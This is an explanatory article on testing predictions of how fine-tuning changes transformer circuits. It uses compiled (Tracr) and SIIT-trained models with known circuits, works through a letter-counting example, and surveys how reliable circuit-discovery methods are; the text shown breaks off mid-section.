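# Testing forecasts of fine-tuning mechanisms on models with known circuits

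## Why forecasts about fine-tuning are tested on models with known circuits

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further after it has already learned something else. A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller dataset so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning often uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network's weights) ten to a thousand times lower than pretraining does. Because the weights already hold a working computation, successful fine-tuning may keep that computation, perhaps with a small change on top, or replace it with a new one.

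A forecast of a fine-tuning mechanism is a written prediction, made before fine-tuning begins, of how a given model's computation will change. In most published work, researchers fine-tune a model first, then examine its internals to explain what changed. Forecasts are much rarer, and scoring them properly requires a model whose original computation the evaluator already knows.

### Inside a transformer

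Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single letters in a toy model) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then update the vector at each position by adding to it. Researchers usually call this running vector the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare it to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

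Each layer contains attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted mix of what the residual stream holds at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

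Every part only adds to the stream, so the scores are (leaving aside a rescaling step) a sum of contributions from the input token, each head and each MLP. Researchers can therefore draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and MLPs as the nodes and an edge wherever one part's output can reach another. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges in this graph that carries out a particular computation. The mechanism is the algorithm plus the circuit that implements it. Two networks can run the same algorithm on different circuits, or give the same answers using different algorithms.

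Researchers often use three tools to study circuits. Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the behaviour depends on it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying circuits, lists zero, an average and a value resampled from another input as the common substitutes. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies one component's activation from one run into the other to see what that component causes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test whether they encode a variable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

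### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took a small transformer that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could keep counting a, add one, and never make a mistake on that data.

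Suppose a network that counts the letter a is fine-tuned to count b, using only strings with one more b than a. Three different networks could answer all of these strings correctly. One still counts a and adds one, another uses its original counting circuit on b, and a third has built a separate circuit for b from other components. On the string aaab, which breaks the pattern, the first answers 4 and the other two answer 1. Testing on strings without the pattern therefore reveals the shortcut, but it cannot distinguish the reused circuit from the new one, because both give the right answer on every string. A wrong answer on aaab also wouldn't prove that the network still used the old circuit, since a new circuit might have learned some other regularity in the training strings and failed for that reason.

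Under reuse, the answers on the new task causally depend on the pretrained circuit. The add-one network is a clear case, since its extra step is a wrapper, a small learned change on top of an otherwise intact circuit. Under replacement, the answers come from a circuit that fine-tuning built, whether or not the old one survives somewhere in the weights. The redirected counter is harder to classify, because that depends on how much of a circuit must stay the same for it to count as the same circuit. The evaluator needs a rule for this before training starts.

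Some evidence suggests that a network's starting circuit carries information about the outcome of fine-tuning. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks that had learned addition equally well, some with the computation concentrated in a small part of the network and others with it spread widely. When fine-tuned on a new operation, the concentrated networks reached 90% test accuracy after 640 passes through the training data. The most spread-out ones needed 1,540, which was no better than the 1,410 for a network starting from scratch. But much of the advantage came from neurons that the concentrated networks had barely used, which suggests spare room for a new circuit at least as much as reuse of the old one. Learning speed is therefore suggestive, but like accuracy, it can't establish whether fine-tuning reused the old circuit or built a new one.

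### When the answer key may be wrong

All of these examples use small networks and artificial tasks, even though people care about real language models. The circuit of a real language model is not known in advance. Someone has to discover it, and discovery goes wrong often enough to make a forecast's score unreliable.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates how much a conclusion about fine-tuning can depend on which components the original circuit includes. It is an after-the-fact analysis of indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on this task strengthened the existing circuit and added no new mechanism. They also found that after three epochs, one attention head in that circuit had begun to behave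 like the heads that write the correct name into the answer. Someone who had defined the original circuit slightly more narrowly, without this head, would have recorded a new component.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two automated circuit discovery methods on six tasks in five language models. Both methods use a backward pass through the network to estimate how much each component matters, and each circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The researchers compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the share of components in either circuit that appear in both. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model scored only 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56. For most tasks, removing a circuit did more damage than removing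 a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But with the method that scored 0.56 across tasks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

When testing a forecast, an evaluator who identifies the circuit with one method before fine-tuning and another afterwards could report that the circuit had been replaced even if the model's weights had not changed. Using the same method throughout avoids this error but risks the opposite one, because a method that returns much the same components for unrelated tasks will tend to show reuse even if fine-tuning replaced the circuit.

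A circuit can mislead even if it passes the standard check, faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the score is highly sensitive to the ablation method. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a different problem by mixing two tasks in one dataset, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. A single circuit found from the mixed data nevertheless scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on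 the box task.

They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. A model may therefore use several mechanisms for a task with a single name. Fine-tuning could reuse one of them and replace another, and any single label for the outcome would then be false.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tries to forecast which components will matter in a real language model, Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model very lightly on 1% of the training data, extrapolated from that small step to rank the components, and counted how many of their top 50 were also in the top 50 of a fully fine-tuned model. The method forecasts which components will matter, not whether fine-tuning reuses or replaces a mechanism. The test was not wholly blind,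 because they used the fully fine-tuned model to decide how far to extrapolate on each task. A bigger problem is that the fully fine-tuned model's ranking is also based on estimated causal effects, with no known circuit to check it against. If the two rankings disagree, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, they may share the same error.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that the mechanisms found in a model's current weights are a poor guide to the mechanisms it will have after further training. That may well be right, but in a natural model a forecast could equally fail because someone misread the original circuit.

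### Three strengths of "known"

A testbed rules out this second explanation by starting from a model, or family of models, whose mechanism is already known. A mechanism can be "known" in three rather different senses, and a forecast that relies on several of them can be checked only as well as the weakest one allows.

The strongest kind of known circuit is in a model whose weights come straight from a program. Lindner and colleagues' Tracr compiler turns a short human-readable program into a working transformer. Because the compiler builds the circuit, researchers know from the start which parts are active and which are idle. Researchers can also set the weights by hand. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a three-layer attention-only model built this way, which reproduced the paper's proposed law of behaviour to within 10⁻¹⁶, or rounding error.

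They add that this does not yet show whether training would produce those weights. When they later trained a small four-layer model from scratch on a synthetic version of the task, it never developed one part of the mechanism, a gate that they had found in pretrained models. Compiled transformers have a similar drawback. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of ordinarily trained models. Fine-tuning might therefore affect them differently too.

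Gupta and colleagues train networks to match a program, which gives the next strongest guarantee about the circuit. Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. During training it swaps the activation of an assigned component for the value it takes on a second input, and rewards the network for giving the output that the program would give under the same swap. It also swaps activations in components that have no assigned role, and rewards the network for keeping its answer the same. Without this second requirement, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output, even though the network's accuracy was perfect and the assigned components behaved as they should.

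These models' circuits are well known only if training worked. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed every swap on the validation data, but then found that setting unassigned components to zero changed the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, though zero ablation is often considered unreliable. Training can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 candidate programs and checked whether each saved network reproduced its program's behaviour on unseen inputs. Twenty-one did not, and another program failed to compile in time, leaving eight. Forecasters should ask for evidence that a network passed this check before relying on its circuit.

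The weakest kind of knowledge about a model covers only the rule that generated its training data. A researcher writes a grammar or a small task and trains an ordinary network on it, and so knows exactly what the right answers are. Jain and colleagues used generated languages of this sort alongside compiled models because it is unclear which capabilities a real language model has or what data it has seen. The researcher controls the training data, but the data do not determine which circuit the network learns.

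In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models learned the same two copying tasks under different training schedules. Under a balanced schedule, patching one input to the second layer's attention (the "keys", which help determine where a head attends) was enough to restore performance on both tasks. Under an imbalanced schedule, one task relied more on that input and the other more on the second layer's MLP. The addition networks that adapted at such different speeds are another example of models learning the same task through different circuits. Someone still has to find the starting circuit in models like these, but a small network and a fully specified task make the finding easier to check.

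### What construction does not fix

Even the strongest of these three kinds of knowledge covers the model only before fine-tuning. A compiler sets every weight at step zero, but the program no longer constrains the weights after the first gradient update. A network trained with SIIT loses the training pressure that kept its unassigned components out of the computation. Even before fine-tuning, those components were guaranteed to be inert only on the original task's inputs. A new task may include other inputs, and an unassigned component may turn out to be useful on them.

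The same construction can lead to different outcomes, and the program alone isn't enough to predict them, so they still have to be measured. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their compiled counter at a low learning rate, its attention stayed on the letter a. At a higher rate, and without the planted pattern, the attention moved.

A testbed gives the evaluator the circuit from before fine-tuning, which suggests where to look for the mechanism afterwards. The evaluator can ablate exactly the components that carried out the original computation and see whether the fine-tuned model's count of b collapses. Evaluators can also use the testbed to check their measuring tools. Gupta and colleagues ran automated discovery methods on their models and found a clear winner between two of them. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, could not separate the two.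 A tool that cannot recover the known circuit before fine-tuning deserves little trust afterwards. Even a tool that recovers it may fail on the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may have spread the computation over components the tool never had to deal with.

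## Compiling a known program into a transformer

Following one small program from source code to matrices shows what a compiler does and what fine-tuning would have to change. The program counts how often the letter a occurs in a string such as abaa, and is similar to the counter that Jain and colleagues compiled.

### The programming language

The program is written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed to match what a transformer can compute (*Thinking Like Transformers*, 2021). Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input `abaa`, the built-in variable `tokens` holds a, b, a, a, and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3.

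Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. The comparison `tokens == "a"` gives true, false, true, true. An MLP can do this because it also works on one position at a time.

Moving information between positions takes two operations. `select` compares a query from each position with a key from every position and records the matches in a true/false grid. For each row of the grid, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions that are true in that row. Together they correspond to an attention head, with the grid as its attention pattern.

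Averaging loses the count. If every position selects all the a's and averages a variable that equals 1 everywhere, the result is 1 whether the string has one a or ten. RASP therefore also has `selector_width`, which returns the number of positions that each row selects. With it, the counter takes three lines:

```
is_a  = (tokens == "a")
picks = select(is_a, True, ==)
count = selector_width(picks)
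```

On abaa, every row of `picks` marks the first, third and fourth positions, so `count` is 3 everywhere.

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs but did not produce the weights. Tracr, whose code DeepMind has published, produces them. It traces the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum string length in advance. It then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and arranges them in layers so that each runs after its inputs are ready.

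Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network even if only one layer uses them. Variables are either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension, and the activation along it is the value. Queries and keys must be categorical, so `is_a` takes up two dimensions, one for true and one for false. The input embedding also gives each letter and each position index its own dimension.

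The counter compiles into two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program begins with an elementwise step and every block must start with attention. The first MLP is a lookup table from letters to `is_a`, and it also writes the constant `True` at every position to serve as the query. The second attention layer and second MLP together compute the selector width.

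### Counting the a's in abaa

Tracr puts a special start token in front of every string, and the count depends on it. The attention head gives each letter a score of 1 if its `is_a` value matches the query and 0 if it doesn't, and it always gives the start token a score of 1. It then multiplies the scores by 100 and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. At the last position of abaa, the calculation looks like this:

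| | start | a | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_a` | – | true | false | true | true |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score × 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Attention weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Value the head reads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head's output is the sum of weights times values, which is 1/4. In general, if the head selects w letters, it splits attention equally among them and the start token, so its output is x = 1/(1 + w). The second MLP inverts this to get w = 1/x − 1, which here is 4 − 1 = 3.

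The start token is a fixed reference whose share of the attention shrinks as the head selects more letters. Weiss and colleagues showed that counting without a start token requires a second head, because the first position must then serve as the reference and may also be one of the letters to count. For ordinary averages, Tracr can instead give the start token a score of 1/2, so that it receives attention only when the head selects nothing else.

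For strings of up to four letters, x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, so the second MLP sorts x into one of five buckets and writes the matching count instead of dividing.

Trained networks sometimes learn the same solution as the compiled program. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to report how often each letter occurs in a string with a start token, and its attention pattern matched the compiled one. But a network trained to reverse strings computed the string's length differently from the program, and networks trained to sort averaged 99.0% accuracy with one layer fewer than the sorting program needs. When training also rewarded matching the program's attention patterns, networks learned those patterns on three harder tasks, with accuracy of 99% or more. A compiled counter is therefore a more plausible stand-in for a trained network than a compiled sorter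 is.

### Which weights must change to count b

Only the first MLP treats a differently from the other letters, using a table that maps a to true and every other letter to false. The head matches true with true and reads the start token, and the second MLP converts fractions to counts, so neither depends on which letter is counted. Swapping the table's entries for a and b is enough to make the network count b. Swapping the embeddings of a and b would have the same effect.

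The add-one wrapper, which works only if every string has exactly one more b than a, would change the second MLP instead. That MLP would write 4 instead of 3 for the bucket at 1/4 and add one to its output for every other bucket. The lookup table and the head would not change.

The programmer could also have skipped `is_a` and written `select(tokens, "a", ==)`. The choice of a would then be stored in the head's query-key matrix, which scores each pair of query and key, and counting b instead would mean moving a 1 from the column for a to the column for b. The two versions give the same answer on every string. But a forecast that fine-tuning will change the attention head's weights might be right for one and wrong for the other, so it has to specify which program the model runs.

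The layout also affects what attention maps can show. In the three-line version, attention can move from a to b while the head's weights stay the same, because only the table that feeds it has changed. An evaluator who looked only at attention maps could mistake this for a new attention mechanism.

The same caution applies to the counter that Jain and colleagues compiled, which also begins with the elementwise comparison. Their version has three blocks because it ends with an extra step that copies each position's count to itself. The published listing compares `is_a` with the position index instead of a constant. Read literally, that gives the number of a's only at the position with index 1, so anyone who reuses the listing should check the compiled model's output at every position.

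### Vocabulary, length and the limits of RASP

The vocabulary has to include every letter that will appear in fine-tuning, because a letter missing at compile time has no dimension and no entry in the lookup table. Jain and colleagues used nine letters.

The maximum length matters for a similar reason, because the second MLP only has buckets for counts that were possible when Tracr compiled the program. Longer strings also make the counts more fragile, because the head's output differs by 0.05 between three a's and four but by less than 0.008 between ten and eleven. One of the example strings in Jain and colleagues' paper has ten b's among more than 40 letters, so even a small disturbance to the attention weights could produce a wrong count.

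Designers also have to decide how much of the string each position can attend to. In RASP, each position attends to the whole string by default, but in most language models it attends only to itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile either kind. In the second kind, the counter gives a running total (1, 1, 2, 3 for abaa), so the evaluator should read the answer at the last position.

Tracr can't combine two selectors with "and" or "or", so the programmer has to merge their variables first, and the merged variable's dimension is the product of the originals' dimensions. RASP also can't express a circuit that makes one next word somewhat more likely and another somewhat less, although circuits in real language models often do this. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses PSL, another symbolic language, which targets left-to-right (decoder)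 transformers.

### Compressing a compiled model

Compiled models waste a lot of space because every variable keeps its own dimensions throughout. Lindner and colleagues tried to compress two compiled models into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix that maps the full residual stream to a smaller one, used it wherever a layer reads or writes, and froze all the other weights. The training loss penalised both wrong answers and layer outputs that differed from the original model's.

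One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, but the model performed essentially as well when compressed to six. In an eight-dimensional version that Lindner and colleagues examined more closely, the variables the program relies on mostly kept separate dimensions, while the position indices overlapped. This overlap is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more variables than it has dimensions. It does little harm here because only one index is active at a time. The compression discarded the letters a, b and c, since the program's output doesn't depend on which of them appears.

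That would be a serious problem for a fine-tuning test. A compressed a-counter would probably lose the information that distinguishes b from the other letters, and training would have to restore it before the counter could count b instead. The add-one wrapper needs no information about b, so compression could make it the easier solution. This is an inference, because Lindner and colleagues did not fine-tune their compressed models. A designer could guard against the problem by making the compression preserve every letter that fine-tuning will use.

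The other program sorts a list of numbers by first computing where each one should go. Its compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original stored each number's target position using one dimension per possible position, while the compressed model appeared to use a single dimension and encode the position as a magnitude. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed model.

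This happened with all but one matrix frozen and a loss that rewarded staying close to the original. Ordinary fine-tuning has neither constraint. Evaluators should therefore expect the encoding of some variables to change even if the algorithm stays the same, and should decide in advance whether to count that as reuse.

### A ready-made set of programs

Testing forecasts takes many cases, and writing RASP is slow. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They chose the algorithms (one replaces each element with the parity of its position) and had a version of GPT-4 write the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. They then tested several models on 101 of the tasks. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 with 20 example programs in its prompt and up to five attempts at each task, although it solved 96% of the 101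 in Python. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

To pass, a program had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, satisfy Tracr's validator, compile, and give the right output again after compilation. The later checks are needed because Tracr does not convert every valid program into equivalent weights. The test inputs had at most ten elements, so anyone fine-tuning on longer strings should recompile and repeat the checks.

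Most of the programs are simple, with three to ten calls to RASP functions, though the longest has 43 and the largest models have up to 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer built the set to test interpretability methods, and it includes no fine-tuning tasks, so a forecaster would have to pair each program with a new task. This is easiest if one constant defines the original task. For example, the other program that Jain and colleagues compiled finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, and the rank appears in only one elementwise step, which compares a count with the number 4. Changing that number gives a new task whose smallest possible solution is known in advance.

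### Why compiled weights train oddly

Tracr's weights are mostly zeros, and Thurnherr and Scheurer warn that they also differ sharply from trained weights in matrix rank. Jain and colleagues found that the zeros often made fine-tuning unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient (the slopes that determine how far each weight moves). Optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight made the instability worse. To keep training stable, the researchers added random noise to the weights on a scale of 0.001, too little to hurt performance, and used stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

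They observed the instability directly but did not measure whether it, or any other unusual property of compiled weights, makes reuse or replacement more likely. The rest of this argument is inference from how Tracr builds its models.

The noise may affect the outcome. An MLP multiplies by two matrices in turn, and the gradient for each one depends on the other, so if both contain only zeros, neither can change. The same is true of the two matrices that carry information through an attention head. Fine-tuning therefore can't use an idle component of this kind, such as the counter's first attention layer, unless its weights are first moved away from zero. Noise moves them, so it could make replacement possible where it otherwise wouldn't be.

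Near-hard attention has the opposite effect. In the worked example, the weight on the letter b is about 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient for a letter's score is proportional to its weight, so training gets practically no signal that attending to b would help, whichever version of the program the model runs. The buckets in the second MLP block the signal further, because a small change in x within a bucket leaves the count unchanged. The weights with the clearest gradient come after the buckets, and these are the weights that the add-one wrapper changes. This should make reuse more likely in the compiled counter, at least when the fine-tuning data contain the planted pattern. It isn't decisive, because Jain and colleagues saw the attention move at a higher learning rate when the data lacked the pattern.

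The factor of 100 is only Tracr's default, so an evaluator could test this by fine-tuning the same program with factors of 100 and 10. With a factor of 10, the weight on b would be about 10⁻⁵, small enough to keep the count accurate but large enough for a usable gradient. Comparing the two results would show how much the hard attention matters.

Tracr's models also lack layer normalisation, a step in most language models that rescales the vectors passing between layers. Without it, an oversized update to one component affects later components at full strength, which might break the old circuit and lead to its replacement. But a new component can also write to the residual stream without changing the size of the variables already there, which would help the old circuit survive alongside it.

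Compiled models also have very little spare capacity, because Tracr supplies only the heads and dimensions the program needs. A new circuit would have to overwrite existing variables or share their dimensions, which should favour reuse. The fast-adapting addition networks, which had spare neurons, fit this idea, although they were trained rather than compiled. Adding heads, MLP neurons and residual dimensions with small random weights would make replacement a realistic possibility. Fine-tuning the same program with and without these additions would show whether the model reused its circuit only because it had no room for another.

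## Putting known circuits into naturally trained weights

Compiled weights are odd because a compiler wrote them. A researcher can instead keep the program and use gradient descent to find the weights, but is then less certain of the circuit. SIIT trains small networks from scratch to follow a program. A more recent method starts from a pretrained language model and trains the program's variables into it. In both cases, how well researchers know the circuit depends on what they penalised during training and what they tested afterwards.

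### Interchange intervention training

SIIT extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The program runs on the source to get the value of one variable, then runs on the base with that value substituted, and the resulting output is the training target. The network also runs on both inputs. In its base run, the part assigned to that variable takes its activations from the source run, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from the target.

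A program that counts the letter a answers 3 on the base input abaa. If `is_a` instead takes its values from the source input bbba, the program answers 1. A network that still answers 3 after the same swap is not getting its count from the part assigned to `is_a`.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x and y", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y and h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y, and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four input combinations. The program has one variable for each input, and they assign these variables to h₁ and h₂.

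Swapping h₁ from a source with x true and y false into a base with x false and y true makes both of the program's variables true, so the program outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95 and outputs "false". Across all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and both hidden units, 6 of the 32 swaps went wrong, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update, which raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly lowered the threshold, fixed all six without changing the network's output on any ordinary input. Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem because no input produces the combination of 0.45 and 0.5.

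In larger networks, the error flows back through both the base run and the source run, so training adjusts how the network computes the variable as well as how it uses it. If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts the network's answer after each of these swaps. In practice, researchers sample pairs, and Geiger and colleagues note that complex networks rarely score perfectly. The method can also start from a pretrained network. Geiger and colleagues used it while fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to label how two sentences relate in meaning.

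### Keeping the other components out

IIT never swaps components that have no assigned variable, so Gupta and colleagues added a strictness loss that swaps them. It replaces an unassigned component's activation on the base input with its activation on the source input, and penalizes the model for not giving the right answer to the base. In the a-counter, replacing an unassigned head's activation on abaa with its activation on bbba should leave the answer at 3. SIIT combines the strictness loss with the IIT loss and a behaviour loss, which trains the model to give the right answer when nothing is swapped.

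The strictness loss does not penalize an unassigned head for adding the same vector to the residual stream on every input, because swapping in the head's activation from another input changes nothing. Later components may still rely on that vector. This probably explains much of the models' sensitivity to zero ablation, since replacing activations with their average, which preserves a constant contribution, had little or no effect. Most of the unassigned components with large effects under zero ablation had small, nearly constant activations. Gupta and colleagues did not explain the few exceptions.

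### How well the circuits in InterpBench hold up

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues built with SIIT, has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow programs that Tracr can compile, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. For the program-based models, training uses the compiled transformer in place of the program. The new network has the same number of layers but up to four attention heads in each, while the compiled model usually has one or two, so the new network has spare heads that the compiled model lacks. One of the models counts the letter a, so a test of fine-tuning from a to b could start from it. Its accuracy is 100%, and swapping unassigned components left its answer unchanged 99.94% of the time.

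Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits in the indirect object identification model and the 16 program-based models they had trained first. They swapped one component at a time and measured how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16, swapping any assigned component changed the output every time. Almost all the unassigned components had no effect, and the largest effect of an unassigned component in any of the models was 9%. One model had an assigned component with no measurable effect. If an evaluator ablated that component after fine-tuning and saw no change, this would not show whether the circuit had survived.

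The contrast with a natural model is large. In the SIIT model for indirect object identification, swapping an assigned component changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and swapping an unassigned one did so at most 0.1% of the time. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, the pretrained language model in which other researchers had worked out the original circuit by hand. Components in that circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average and components outside it 0.9%, and some of the outsiders had larger effects than some of the members. (They left out the first layer's MLP, which the hand-made circuit does not cover. Swapping it changed the answer 99.9% of the time.)

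The SIIT models did much worse when Gupta and colleagues ablated all the unassigned components at once. When they replaced these components' activations with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with a numerical answer, they counted an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more, and accuracy fell to 52.5% and 0%. The model that scored 0% outputs the fraction of the letters so far that are x. Even with a tolerance of 0.25 on this number between 0 and 1, it was right only 84% of the time. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components together can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and that natural models have the same problem.

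Another possible cause is that the original training procedure swapped only one unassigned component at a time. Evan Anders (2024) suggested in a forum post that this could let a network develop backups. Two unassigned heads might both copy the work of the assigned head, and a later MLP could then ignore whichever of the three differed from the other two. To prevent this, he swapped a random half of the unassigned components, on average, at every step. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added later, so these may be more robust when an evaluator ablates all the unassigned components together. Evaluators should run this ablation before fine-tuning, because a backup that was there from the start could later look like a new circuit.

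### Similar weights, similar circuits

The weights of SIIT models look much more natural than those of compiled models. Gupta and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to report the fraction of x's and compared the distribution of its weights with those of other models for the same program. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled model, 0.16 for the SIIT model and 0.12 for the model trained without the strictness loss. They also compared how the models' accuracy changed after a discovery method removed the components it classified as unimportant. The correlation with the natural models was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones.

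None of this shows that SIIT models respond to fine-tuning as naturally trained ones do. The first comparison covers a single program, and two networks can have the same spread of weights but very different gradients. Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients in their SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every swap.

InterpBench also has fewer distinct circuits than models. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* sorted 84 of the InterpBench models by circuit, 48 had the same circuit as one of 8 others, and one released model was defective. Anders, who worked with the early models, found that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their task. Models can share a circuit even if they compute different functions. For example, one program cubes each number in a list and another takes the square root of each, and both need only a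 lookup table in an MLP. If someone fine-tuned the cubing model to take square roots, the old and new circuits would both be described as "this MLP", even if training had rewritten the whole table.

SIIT specifies which head or MLP does a task but not how. Gupta and colleagues say that an assigned head may do its task through the matrices that decide where it attends, those that decide what it copies, or both. In the a-counter, forecasting that attention will move from a to b therefore requires inspecting the inside of the head before fine-tuning, because the program no longer specifies where the choice of letter is stored. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models with variables assigned to parts of a head's activation. For indirect object identification, the known circuit is even coarser, because each step of the program corresponds to a whole layer.

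### Testing discovery methods on the models

InterpBench's main purpose is to test methods that search for circuits automatically. Gupta and colleagues compared five such methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random connection outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one after another and drops those that matter little, beat both versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. It also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once. There was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and a variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two inputs.

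Compiled models can make a method look better than it is. ACDC found the right components at least as well in the compiled version as in the SIIT version for almost every program, and the right connections at least as well for all but five. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trained a graph neural network on the known circuits of some models to predict those of others. The network's median score was 0.946 on 16 models it had not seen, which is good, but it still ranked some connections outside the circuit above some inside it, even in very small models.

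Gupta and colleagues suspect that the small gradients are why edge attribution patching and subnetwork probing did badly. Training on a new task would probably change the gradients, so a method that relies on them could become more or less accurate after fine-tuning. Some of the apparent change in the circuit would then come from the method. ACDC should be less affected, because it measures the effects of interventions directly.

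### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas a pretrained language model has many abilities that fine-tuning might draw on. Anders trained small transformers to do several tasks, with circuits that share an MLP but use separate attention heads. The four tasks were checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether left parentheses outnumber right ones, removing adjacent duplicates from a string, and removing every letter that has already appeared. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and one head reads it.

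The models would be useful for studying questions that can't be studied with a single-task model, such as which of two abilities fine-tuning will reuse, or whether retraining on one task damages another that uses the same MLP. Anders did not fine-tune them. He had hoped sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but he ran out of time to check.

His parentheses task also shows that a swap test can easily be uninformative. Almost all random strings of parentheses are unbalanced, so a network can be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Swapping activations between two random strings rarely changes the correct answer, so a network with no circuit would pass most of the swaps. Anders therefore built a dataset with many balanced strings and many that fail only one of the two conditions for balance. For any fine-tuning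 task, the evaluator likewise has to choose pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the answer.

### Distilling a program into GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put programs into GPT-2-large, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text. They compiled each program with Tracr and fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its residual stream contained the compiled model's variables. A learned matrix projects GPT-2's residual stream onto the smaller one of the compiled model. Training uses three losses with equal weight:

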